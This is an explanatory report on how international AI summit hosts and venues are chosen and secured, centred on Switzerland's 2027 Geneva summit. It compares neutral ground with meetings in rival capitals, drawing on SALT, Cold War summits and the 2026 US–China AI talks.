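# Choosing hosts and securing venues for international AI summits

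## What hosting an AI summit involves and how hosts have been chosen

Since November 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), each in a different country. Ministers attend along with AI companies, researchers, international organisations and civil society groups, and presidents and prime ministers attend some of the summits too. They discuss how AI could help medicine, agriculture or the climate, what dangers it carries, and what governments should do about both. The first summit was at Bletchley Park in England, and the fifth will be in Geneva in June 2027.

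The AI summit series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each summit depends on a government offering to hold it. That government is the host state. The summit takes place on its territory, and the government is responsible for entry, policing and logistics. The venue is the city and building where people meet. For 2027, the host state is Switzerland and the venue is Palexpo, an exhibition and conference centre in Geneva.

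Nobody is formally responsible for choosing the host. The most detailed account of how hosts are chosen is UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), which consists of two draft cabinet papers from May and December 2025 that the Swiss authorities released under their freedom of information law. UVEK is the Swiss department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, and EDA is the foreign ministry. The final papers may differ from the drafts. The two departments told the cabinet that no formal process exists, but that an informal troika has emerged in which the past, present and next hosts work together. In December they added that the sitting host has a say in where the next summit goes, and that India, as host in February 2026, would therefore decide on 2027. This is a custom, which proposals for a formal selection procedure would replace.

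### What the host controls

The host first decides whom to invite. Entry to the core summit in Geneva is by invitation only. Switzerland would rather have ministers responsible for AI attend than heads of state and government, and it will also invite representatives of the earlier host states, according to Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. Each attendee also needs accreditation, which is the host's or organiser's approval for a named individual to enter the meeting, and foreign delegates may need a visa.

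Sponsors get places too. Under the draft terms that UVEK and EDA drew up, a company paying CHF 250,000 or more receives six admissions to the core summit, two of them with VIP status, while one paying CHF 5,000 receives one. The Swiss Federal Council has since promised, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, but this promise does not cover admission to the summit.

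The host also proposes the agenda, which has changed markedly from one host to the next. For Geneva, the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The host's role gives its parliament an influence over the international agenda that no other parliament has. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members from all six parliamentary groups have asked for more resources and a focus on global AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Council opposed a motion that would have obliged it to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks.

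The host also has practical powers. Its police and contractors check bags and guard ministers, and its technicians run the venue's network. It pays for the interpreters and the video stream, so it in effect decides which sessions the outside world can follow. It also strongly influences the written record. Switzerland is aiming for a joint declaration that participants would develop further a year later in the United Arab Emirates, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

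### The summits so far

The dates and levels of the first three summits below follow UVEK and EDA's account. Those for New Delhi come from The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva date and venue come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office.

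| Date | Host state | Venue | Level and participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Park | Heads of state and government |
| May 2024 | South Korea | Seoul | Ministers; more modest in scope and rank |
| February 2025 | France | Paris | Heads of state and government; few from the global South apart from India |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi | Heads of state and ministers; 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration |
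| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Palexpo, Geneva | Ministers (planned) |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The figure of 88 for New Delhi is the number of states and international organisations that endorsed the final declaration, not the number of participating states.

### How Switzerland secured the 2027 summit

Albert Rösti, the minister who heads UVEK, voiced Swiss interest at Bletchley Park and again in Paris. By then the next summit had already gone to India, as Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in Paris, where he opened the meeting with President Emmanuel Macron. Switzerland therefore aimed to host the one after that.

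In the first draft paper, UVEK and the foreign ministry (EDA) gave the Swiss Federal Council the choice of hosting the summit or declining, and argued for hosting at ministerial level on a budget of about CHF 5 million. UVEK offered CHF 2 million and the foreign ministry about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of about CHF 2 million. Under the draft's terms, the summit could not take place in Switzerland if nobody had filled the gap by the end of 2025. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council declared its intention to host the summit in Geneva (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025).

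The departments wanted to present Switzerland as a place for AI research and business and as a bridge-builder between rival powers. They also worried about Geneva, because they believed the United Nations headquarters was trying to pull digital policy towards New York and states in the Gulf and in Europe were courting international organisations for their own cities. At a Swiss industry forum in September 2026, Rösti put the country's appeal to AI companies first among the summit's aims, Cash reported.

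By December 2025 the departments had pledges of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society bodies, CHF 1.75 million of it in writing or under contract, but they did not yet have India's agreement. They reported "certain positive signals" from New Delhi, noted that other countries also wanted the 2027 summit, and expected an answer only shortly before India's own summit. Meanwhile, Switzerland campaigned by taking a co-chair's seat in the working groups for the Indian summit, seeking out governments that backed its bid and planning a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum. The draft budget set aside CHF 130,000 for the bid, including an exhibition stand and a Swiss event in New Delhi.

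On 28 January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council confirmed in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the funding and completed its preparations, and said the final decision would come at the Delhi summit. Switzerland therefore had a budget, a project team and sponsors before that decision was made. On 19 February, President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi, with Modi present, that Switzerland was ready to host. Swissinfo reported that he named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028 in the same remarks.

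In July Rösti announced the summit's date and building while opening AI for Good, the annual AI conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The summit and AI for Good will run back to back in 2027, according to NDTV (2026). On 12 August the Swiss Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, as its Delegate for the summit, and put the cost of the main event at around CHF 6 million.

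That is much less than the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris cost. UVEK and EDA put British spending at about CHF 43 million. For Paris, their first draft gives EUR 13 million before security costs, and their second gives about CHF 11 million. Geneva saves money in part by sharing a week with AI for Good. The itemised draft of December 2025 came to CHF 4.885 million before a 10% reserve, including CHF 1 million for Palexpo's rent and services, CHF 600,000 for security, CHF 575,000 for publicity, CHF 500,000 for an events agency and CHF 250,000 for translation.

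The other saving comes from inviting ministers instead of heads of state and government. A leaders' summit would have cost several million francs more in security, protocol and hospitality, and the departments recommended ministers on those grounds, while conceding that the leaders' summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris had drawn far more attention than Seoul. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* also gives cost as the reason for dropping a leaders' meeting. The host's budget has therefore largely determined the rank of other countries' delegations.

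Public sources show in some detail how Switzerland campaigned for the 2027 summit, but not how India made its decision. The Swiss releases and drafts do not give the criteria India used to judge the candidates. The departments did not name the rival bidders or the governments that supported Switzerland, nor did they explain how the United Arab Emirates came to be settled as the 2028 host at the same time as Geneva was for 2027. The Federal Council also did not name the outside contributors when it declared the funding secure in January, as IT Magazine noted in *Bund stellt Finanzierung für Genfer KI-Gipfel 2027 sicher* (2026).

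### Other kinds of meeting

Governments also discuss AI outside the summit series. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, and Geneva hosted its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to PCtipp's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti eröffnet Weltgipfel AI for Good*. The Dialogue's mandate comes from the member states collectively, so it does not depend on one government volunteering.

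The United States and China also hold direct talks, which they host themselves. Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) lists summits in Beijing and Washington in 2026, with a further meeting due in Shenzhen in November. In Washington, the two leaders agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

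Technical meetings of AI security institutes are smaller still. These institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their staff meet to compare test methods and findings, not to negotiate declarations.

### Why a public conference and a closed negotiation need different security

The Geneva summit will be mostly a public conference. The draft budget included catering for about 2,200 people at the core event, and the sponsor brochure advertised more than 10,000 participants over the week. With crowds of that size, the host has to screen people and their belongings, keep attackers away from ministers and protect the video stream from disruption. Eavesdropping is a minor concern because the talks are public.

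Spying matters a great deal in a closed negotiation. A few dozen delegates are easy to screen at the door, but their draft texts, fallback positions and calls home are worth stealing. While the host's police protect everyone at a public conference against outsiders, its intelligence service may be among those listening to a negotiation. That service has easier access than anyone else to the building, the network and the hotels, and more guards at the entrance won't stop it. The draft Geneva budget suits a public conference. It covers entry checks, extra protection for ministers and cybersecurity, but has no separate line for rooms secured against listening. A summit that ends in a joint declaration usually includes a closed negotiation too, so the host has to provide for both.

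The stakes are higher still when delegations discuss confidential model information, meaning non-public facts about an AI system. The most valuable kind is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since whoever copies them has the model. Training methods would help a rival build something similar. Unpublished test results reveal what a model can do, for example in hacking, and an attacker could use a list of its vulnerabilities to get around its safeguards. Incident records describe what went wrong and may also expose the weak points of whoever suffered the damage. Delegations have no obvious reason to bring weights to a summit, but the other kinds of information are harder to keep out of conversation. The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the American and Chinese sides to exchange best practices for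 testing advanced models before release, and it is hard to discuss a test for long without touching on its results.

### Three positions on where to meet

There are three main positions on where international AI summits should take place. The first is to use neutral ground, in a state that is neither a main party to the talks nor bound to one by alliance, so that no main party negotiates at home. The second is to meet in the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, because the companies, the models and the officials who can make commitments are there. The third is to spread the role, either by rotating hosts in an agreed order or by using United Nations seats such as Geneva and New York. The current series rotates hosts, loosely, without an agreed order. Geneva fits more than one position because it is the next stop in that rotation, a United Nations seat and a city in a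 traditionally neutral country, so a successful summit there in 2027 would not show which of these qualities had mattered.

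## The case for neutral ground

When two rivals negotiate in one of their capitals, the host has two advantages before talks begin. The visiting leader's trip can look like a concession, and the visiting delegation works in a city where the host runs the police, the telephone network and the intelligence service. Supporters of neutral ground want to remove both advantages by meeting in a third country, so that neither side has to travel to the other or work in a venue the other controls.

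Another argument for neutral ground applies to meetings with many participants. A small state that sends its minister to Washington or Beijing for talks on AI may seem to have picked a side. In Geneva, the same minister can agree with the United States on one point and China on the next without being the guest of either.

The Swiss government makes its own case in softer terms. Its ambassador Thomas Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, told the Indian summit that the Swiss "will only be the facilitators, trying to build bridges". They would look first for areas where governments already share a vision, work on practical steps there, and build on existing forums instead of duplicating them. Katharina Frey, who advises the Swiss foreign ministry on AI, was more direct in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). The name "Geneva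 AI Summit", she said, "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality".

Other Swiss arguments have little to do with neutrality. Rösti (2026), in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, argued that no other place has such a concentration of international organisations, scientific expertise, humanitarian actors and diplomatic institutions, and NDTV quoted him as calling Geneva "the natural home for this work". *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*, on the foreign ministry's About Switzerland website, cites a tradition of mediation and Geneva's part in digital policy since the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003. Mediation does depend on neutrality, but the organisations would be just as useful if Switzerland belonged to a military alliance, so they support the case for United Nations seats more than the case for neutral ground.

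In New Delhi, Swiss President Parmelin urged smaller states to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Reuters' *Swiss president calls for strong AI governance at India AI Summit* reports that he named the United States and China as the dominant powers and said other countries had to cooperate.

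### Why Biden and Putin met in Geneva

US President Joe Biden and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021, when relations between their countries were very poor. In Swissinfo's *Biden-Putin summit*, the Swiss radio correspondent Gsteiger gave three criteria to explain the choice of Geneva. These are Gsteiger's analysis, and neither government published such a list, but they are specific enough to apply to other meetings.

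One criterion is infrastructure. Geneva has the conference facilities of a major United Nations seat, and the United States and Russia both keep large missions there with well-funded intelligence sections. Their security experts also know the city. The Local's *Why peace capital Geneva is a favoured spot* reports that the two missions stand a few hundred metres apart. After the summit, deputy foreign ministers Wendy Sherman and Sergei Ryabkov met at the American mission in July and at the Russian one in September.

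Another consideration is what the location signals. Relations were too bad, Gsteiger wrote, for either president to accept an invitation to "enemy territory". A NATO country was also out of the question, although Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had met in Prague in 2010. He thought Russia would probably have refused Helsinki too, because Finland was working more and more closely with NATO.

The remaining criterion is each side's relationship with the host. The Kremlin liked Switzerland, especially because it had not joined Western sanctions against Russia. Washington had quarrelled with the Swiss over Holocaust-era funds and banking secrecy, but those disputes had faded.

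Conditions like these can change quickly. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Finland joined NATO in 2023. Geneva therefore no longer meets the third criterion as it did in 2021, at least for Russia. The main rivals in AI are the United States and China, and Russia's view of Switzerland in 2021 is weak evidence of China's view now, so organisers have to ask both the US and Chinese governments about the proposed host for each summit.

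### How the SALT talks came to open in Helsinki

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 to limit their nuclear missiles and missile defences. American records show in detail how the two governments chose a site, and the process was disorderly.

On 11 June 1969, US Secretary of State William Rogers met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who was about to leave for Moscow. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces Rogers's report to President Richard Nixon that evening. Rogers had offered to start the talks on 30 or 31 July and said Washington was flexible about the site. They had discussed Geneva before, but Rogers now thought it less suitable "because of other activities going on there" and mentioned Vienna and Helsinki instead. He also suggested that a team from one side might spend a couple of weeks in the other's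 capital, so that both governments could see how the talks might run before choosing a permanent location.

Nine days later Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later the chief American delegate, gave Rogers a paper on the advantages and disadvantages of the possible sites. Smith wrote that he wanted a site that would reduce the "circus" aspects of the talks. He ranked Washington and Moscow first, followed by the neutral cities of Vienna, Geneva and Helsinki. Rogers had already offered the Soviets Helsinki, Smith's last choice.

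Moscow chose Helsinki. In his memoirs, which the U.S. State Department quotes, Smith wrote that the Soviets "naturally pounced" on a city "almost at Leningrad's back door". He hated losing what he called "this first trick in the SALT game" and complained repeatedly to Rogers and the White House. He argued that Helsinki was unfit for negotiations in winter, and he had security officials warn of the many Soviet agents working in Finland. But Rogers felt that the United States had offered a choice and the Soviets had accepted it, which amounted to a contract.

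In October, Dobrynin brought to the Oval Office a draft announcement proposing that the talks open in Helsinki on 17 November. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nixon, who preferred Vienna, asked why Helsinki had been chosen. Dobrynin replied that the site made little difference to the Soviet Union, which had gone along with one of the places Rogers had proposed. Nixon said that Rogers had been instructed to point out Helsinki's difficulties. Dobrynin answered that all Rogers had told the Soviet foreign minister was "to hell with 'Sinki", which was not a diplomatic suggestion. He then suggested that the talks begin in Helsinki and move to Vienna. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, said that Washington had to consult some allies but saw no insuperable difficulties.

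Accounts of the Soviet motive differ. Smith stressed how close Helsinki was to Soviet territory, while Dobrynin professed not to care. In *Salt and Pepper*, an opinionated report, the American journalist Gereben (1969), writing from Helsinki, claimed that Moscow wanted Helsinki in order to avoid Vienna. Austria had protested loudly against the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia and had taken in refugees, while Finland, with its long Soviet border, had kept quiet. Gereben gave no source for the claim that Vienna was "really out", and Dobrynin's own offer of Vienna counts against it. Gereben is more useful on how the two neutral countries differed, since he describes Finland as having to be careful with Moscow and Austria as closer to the West.

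After agreeing on neutral ground, the two governments still argued over which neutral city to choose, as they had reasons to prefer one over another.

Helsinki also drew the crowd that Smith had feared. Some 220 foreign correspondents came for the opening, according to Time's *SMILES AND SUSPICION AT SALT* (1969). The delegations responded by accepting a Soviet proposal to ban all news announcements and background briefings. Gereben describes reporters rushing to a notice board to learn only that the negotiators had met for one hour and 35 minutes. The two sides could have agreed to the same ban in any city. If the parties to an AI negotiation want privacy, a rule on publicity may therefore matter more than a quiet venue.

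### Why the talks settled in Geneva

Smith obtained a White House promise that the United States would not accept Helsinki for later phases, but as he wrote, "Later we had to compromise". The second round took place in Vienna between April and August 1970, according to the U.S. State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972*. The talks then alternated between the two cities, with rounds four and six in Vienna and rounds five and seven in Helsinki, according to the department's index to the records.

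The sources disagree about how many cities hosted the talks. The U.S. State Department's introduction to the records and General Edward Rowny, the U.S. military representative at the follow-on SALT II talks, both mention Geneva as a third city. But Helsinki and Vienna hosted at least six of the first seven rounds, so Geneva cannot have had an equal share in the rotation.

In his oral history, *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny says the rotation ended because moving between cities became "such a logistic headache" that both sides settled on Geneva, where they held SALT II and later the START talks on reducing nuclear arsenals. This is one negotiator's recollection and he doesn't list the difficulties, but the conditions in Helsinki suggest what they were. Time reported that the 26 American delegates worked from temporary offices in the US consulate. Workers had torn out a glass partition between two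 offices in the embassy to fit a conference table, and the room still barely held the negotiators and translators. Each time a delegation moves, it has to find new offices, housing and secure communications.

The pace of the talks also favoured a fixed site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the SALT II delegations met nearly continuously in Geneva after 1974. Teams that work all year need permanent offices and staff who know the city, and both sides could base them at their missions there.

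An annual AI summit lasts two days, and the new host bears most of the cost of moving it, so the history of SALT is a weak argument against changing the summit's location every year. That history is more relevant to permanent work between governments, such as the US-China incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo expects such a channel to need dedicated technical staff and says its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If these staff have to meet regularly, a fixed neutral city would spare them the problem Rowny describes.

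### Coin tosses and embassies

American and Soviet negotiators meeting on neutral ground often held their talks in each other's embassies. In Helsinki, they held the first session at the American embassy and the second, two days later, at the Soviet embassy. They tossed an American quarter to decide who would speak first. Time reported that the Soviets called tails and won.

In June 1979, US President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Vienna to sign the SALT II treaty. On the eve of the ceremonies, the two sides still had not settled which country would give the first state dinner and which embassy would hold the first business meetings. David Aaron of the US National Security Council and Alexander Bessmertnykh of the Soviet embassy in Washington flipped another quarter to decide. Time reported that Bessmertnykh called "eagles" and lost.

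Status still mattered on neutral ground, but the remaining question was minor enough to settle with a coin toss. The two governments would have been very unlikely to choose between Washington and Moscow that way.

In practice, "neither controls the building" meant that the two sides alternated embassies and each controlled the building in turn. Two delegations can easily arrange this, but the dozens at an AI summit cannot. They have to share one venue, which the host state controls. Neutral ground prevents the rivals from controlling the building, but every delegation has to trust the host.

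### Why results by venue prove little

Comparing the number of agreements reached in neutral cities with the number reached in rival capitals would be convenient. American and Soviet leaders held six summits between 1972 and 1979. *Historical Research Project No. 1454* (1985), a secret study by State Department historians, describes them. The CIA has since released its copy.

| Date | Place | Main result |
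|---|---|---|
| May 1972 | Moscow | Treaty limiting missile defences and interim SALT agreement |
| June 1973 | Washington, Camp David and San Clemente | Ten agreements, including one on preventing nuclear war |
| June–July 1974 | Moscow | Treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests |
| November 1974 | Vladivostok | Agreement in principle on the basis for SALT II |
| July–August 1975 | Helsinki | No substantive progress on SALT |
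| June 1979 | Vienna | SALT II treaty; little movement on other issues |

The four summits on this list held in the rivals' own countries look better than the two held on neutral ground, but this does not show that neutral ground hurts negotiations. Leaders visit each other when relations are good, and good relations also make agreements easier. When distrust is high, they meet elsewhere, as Biden and Putin did, and are less likely to agree in any venue. Statisticians call this a selection problem, and it means that a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of the venue from that of the relationship.

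The list also credits the cities where leaders signed agreements rather than those where delegations negotiated them. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements in Moscow, but their negotiators had worked on them for two and a half years in Helsinki and Vienna. Delegations in Geneva did much of the work on the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna.

Vienna in 1979 comes closest to a fair test, because the venue was not chosen out of distrust. The last summit in either country had been at Vladivostok, so protocol made it the Americans' turn to host. Soviet officials apparently said that Brezhnev was too ill for the long journey, and the two sides agreed on Vienna. But his illness also weakened the summit, so its results cannot show what the venue contributed. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned Carter beforehand that Brezhnev could manage only two short sessions a day even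 at his best, and that real negotiation on the central issues was unlikely.

Opinions from people involved are the next best evidence. The historians thought that a more neutral place such as Vienna had "certain advantages for constructive discussions". Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, observed that the site allowed for less fanfare and fraternisation than one in the United States. This supports the modest claim that meeting on neutral ground reduces ceremony. It is less clear whether it also helps leaders agree, since Nixon and Brezhnev deliberately made time to socialise at their more productive meetings.

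The same caution applies to the United States and China. They agreed on their AI dialogue in Washington, but this does not prove that capitals are better venues, because two governments willing to exchange visits may already have been willing to talk about AI. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, a neutral venue would not have produced much more.

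SALT, the leaders' summits and the Biden-Putin meeting show how rivals use neutral ground. But each had only two parties, so they also give no evidence for the argument that smaller countries attend more readily or speak more freely there.

### A neutral host has interests too

A neutral host may still care a great deal about the result, since a country with no interest in it would have little reason to pay for the event. Switzerland is open about its interest. The Swiss Federal Council said in 2025 that the summit would let the country help shape the debate on AI governance. The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) added that the summit would strengthen Switzerland's position in digital policy.

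The Swiss also have views on what the rules should be. The government wants the summit to stress international law and fundamental rights. Schneider led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and he used his speech in New Delhi to recommend it to countries well beyond Europe. Parmelin's call for small states to organise is also hardly neutral, at least to the powers whose influence he wants to limit. But the Federal Council opposed the motion on a binding agreement. Delegations should expect a neutral host with a moderate position on AI governance.

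Espionage is also a problem, because neutral cities attract the rivals' spies. Time reported that American security officials in Helsinki suspected the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, of placing listening equipment in three apartment buildings within 100 yards of the US consulate, but it did not report that anyone had found a device. According to The Local, the Americans and Russians both have a considerable intelligence presence in Geneva. The host's own intelligence service is a risk too, and a visiting delegation has no good way to check what that service passes on to others.

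Supporters of neutral ground can reply that delegations bring their own protection. The SALT teams met in their own embassies and brought security staff. American negotiators also returned to Helsinki for later rounds despite Smith's warnings, so Washington evidently considered the risk acceptable. At an AI summit in Geneva, a large country can hold its confidential discussions at its own mission. A small delegation with a few rented hotel rooms has much less protection, although neutral ground is supposed to help such delegations.

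The reply also weakens the original argument. If embassies and security staff are enough to protect a delegation in Geneva, they should offer some protection in Washington or Beijing, where the main rivals also have embassies. A neutral city would then be safer only by degree. A rival's intelligence service has the help of the local police and telephone companies in its own capital, but in a neutral city it has that help only if the host chooses to give it.

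## The case for meeting in the leading AI powers

Supporters of meeting in the leading AI powers argue that decisions come from leaders, and leaders visit each other's capitals. They say this justifies the greater risk a delegation takes in a rival's capital than in a neutral city. A president can accept a limit on the country's AI programmes on the spot, while a negotiator in Geneva has to ask for instructions first. A visit also sets a deadline, because officials who have argued for months need something ready when the leader arrives.

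Another reason to meet in the United States or China is that most of the strongest AI models come from there, so either country can call in the people who build them and the government experts who test them. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were likely guests at the White House dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026. But attending a dinner is different from taking part in negotiations, and Stan added that the same group had met in Beijing in May. Because chief executives travel easily, the host's advantage is probably larger with test engineers, whose equipment and internal systems stay at home.

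### Why Britain chose Bletchley Park

Britain offered some of the same advantages in 2023, although its AI industry is much smaller than the American or Chinese one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government had recently set up the team that became AISI to test advanced models. The government chose Bletchley Park for its place in the history of computing. Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked there during the Second World War, and Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, ran there.

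Britain also invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, against the wishes of some British politicians, and both China and the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before release. This agreement was more specific than the declaration, and it required companies and testers to be present. But several of the companies had travelled from the United States to attend. The summit therefore shows the value of a host with testing expertise and good relations with the companies, and that host need not be one of the two main powers.

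### How reciprocity works

The main objection to meeting in a rival's capital is that it puts the visitor at a disadvantage. The usual answer is to alternate visits, so that each side bears the disadvantage in turn.

When one government invites another, the guest accepts the drawbacks of travelling and expects to host the next meeting in return. The two sides may fix the date of that meeting before the first one ends. At the banquet in Beijing on 14 May 2026, US President Donald Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September (The Washington Times, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then listed the return visit and referred to a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". Trump hosted Xi in September.

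Each host also has a reason to treat its guest well, since it will soon be the guest. Trump had received Xi in person in Washington, and in November Xi returned the gesture by meeting him at the airport in Shenzhen. Xi had not met a foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Alternating visits between two countries addresses concerns about status better than concerns about secrecy. A warm welcome at the second meeting can make up for a cool one at the first, but a secret that the host overhears at the first is still lost when the roles reverse. Both intelligence services get the same opportunity, which may be fair to the two governments but does not help a company whose confidential model information ends up with a rival.

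The exchange also has to continue. The government that travels first accepts a disadvantage immediately and has to trust that the other will visit in return.

### Moscow in 1972 and Washington in 1987

The United States and the Soviet Union used this arrangement over many years. Nixon and Brezhnev, for example, took turns hosting each other between 1972 and 1974.

The Moscow summit of 1972 is good evidence for the deadline argument. A few disputes over the SALT agreements remained when Nixon arrived, including one over submarine-launched missiles. Kissinger and Soviet officials settled them that week, in time for the signing, while the delegations in Helsinki finished the text.

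The exchange broke down after the Vladivostok summit of November 1974. It was the Americans' turn to host, but no Soviet leader came to Washington until Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987, thirteen years later.

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty during that visit, banning both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their delegations had negotiated the treaty in Geneva, and the two leaders had argued over its main terms in Reykjavik in 1986. Reagan travelled to Moscow in 1988, where he and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents that brought the treaty into force.

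In both cases, leaders made the final decisions or signed in a capital, but delegations did most of the drafting on neutral ground. The United States and China have divided their work on AI in a similar way. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on AI talks when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva the following May. The case for capitals is therefore strongest for leaders' meetings and much weaker for the months of technical work before them.

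### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president in nearly nine years. He and Xi discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention this agreement. The White House *Fact Sheet* of 17 May covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths in some detail but omits AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

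Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo called China and the United States "leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together. He gave no date, level or agenda for the talks, and Stan later concluded that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in Beijing.

Specialists disagreed about the value of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on the central disputes over science and technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society saw more potential in AI safety. She wrote that the American company Anthropic had drawn attention to cyber risks with the limited release of its Mythos model, and that Beijing feared American firms could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.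 On her account, China had its own reason to want talks, wherever they were held. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

Xi's return visit gave officials a deadline. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments planned to hold the talks before Xi arrived on 24 September. These would be the first AI talks between them under the Trump administration. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

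### Washington, September 2026

The Washington meeting produced the clearest result. On 26 September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They would also continue the AI dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

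These agreements covered talks and warnings, and neither government accepted limits on the models its companies may build or release. CBS News reported no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

During the visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called it unprecedented for the two presidents to exchange visits within half a year. Washington did not take up his proposal on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and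 that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Three days after the new chip rules, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

In the Chinese account, which came first, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it reported no agreement on AI and did not mention the military use of AI.

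Bessent went further on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports him saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first statement is broader, and would require a person to take part whenever AI chose a target or moved a drone. The second might only require a person to approve the start of a large operation.

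Later that day Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

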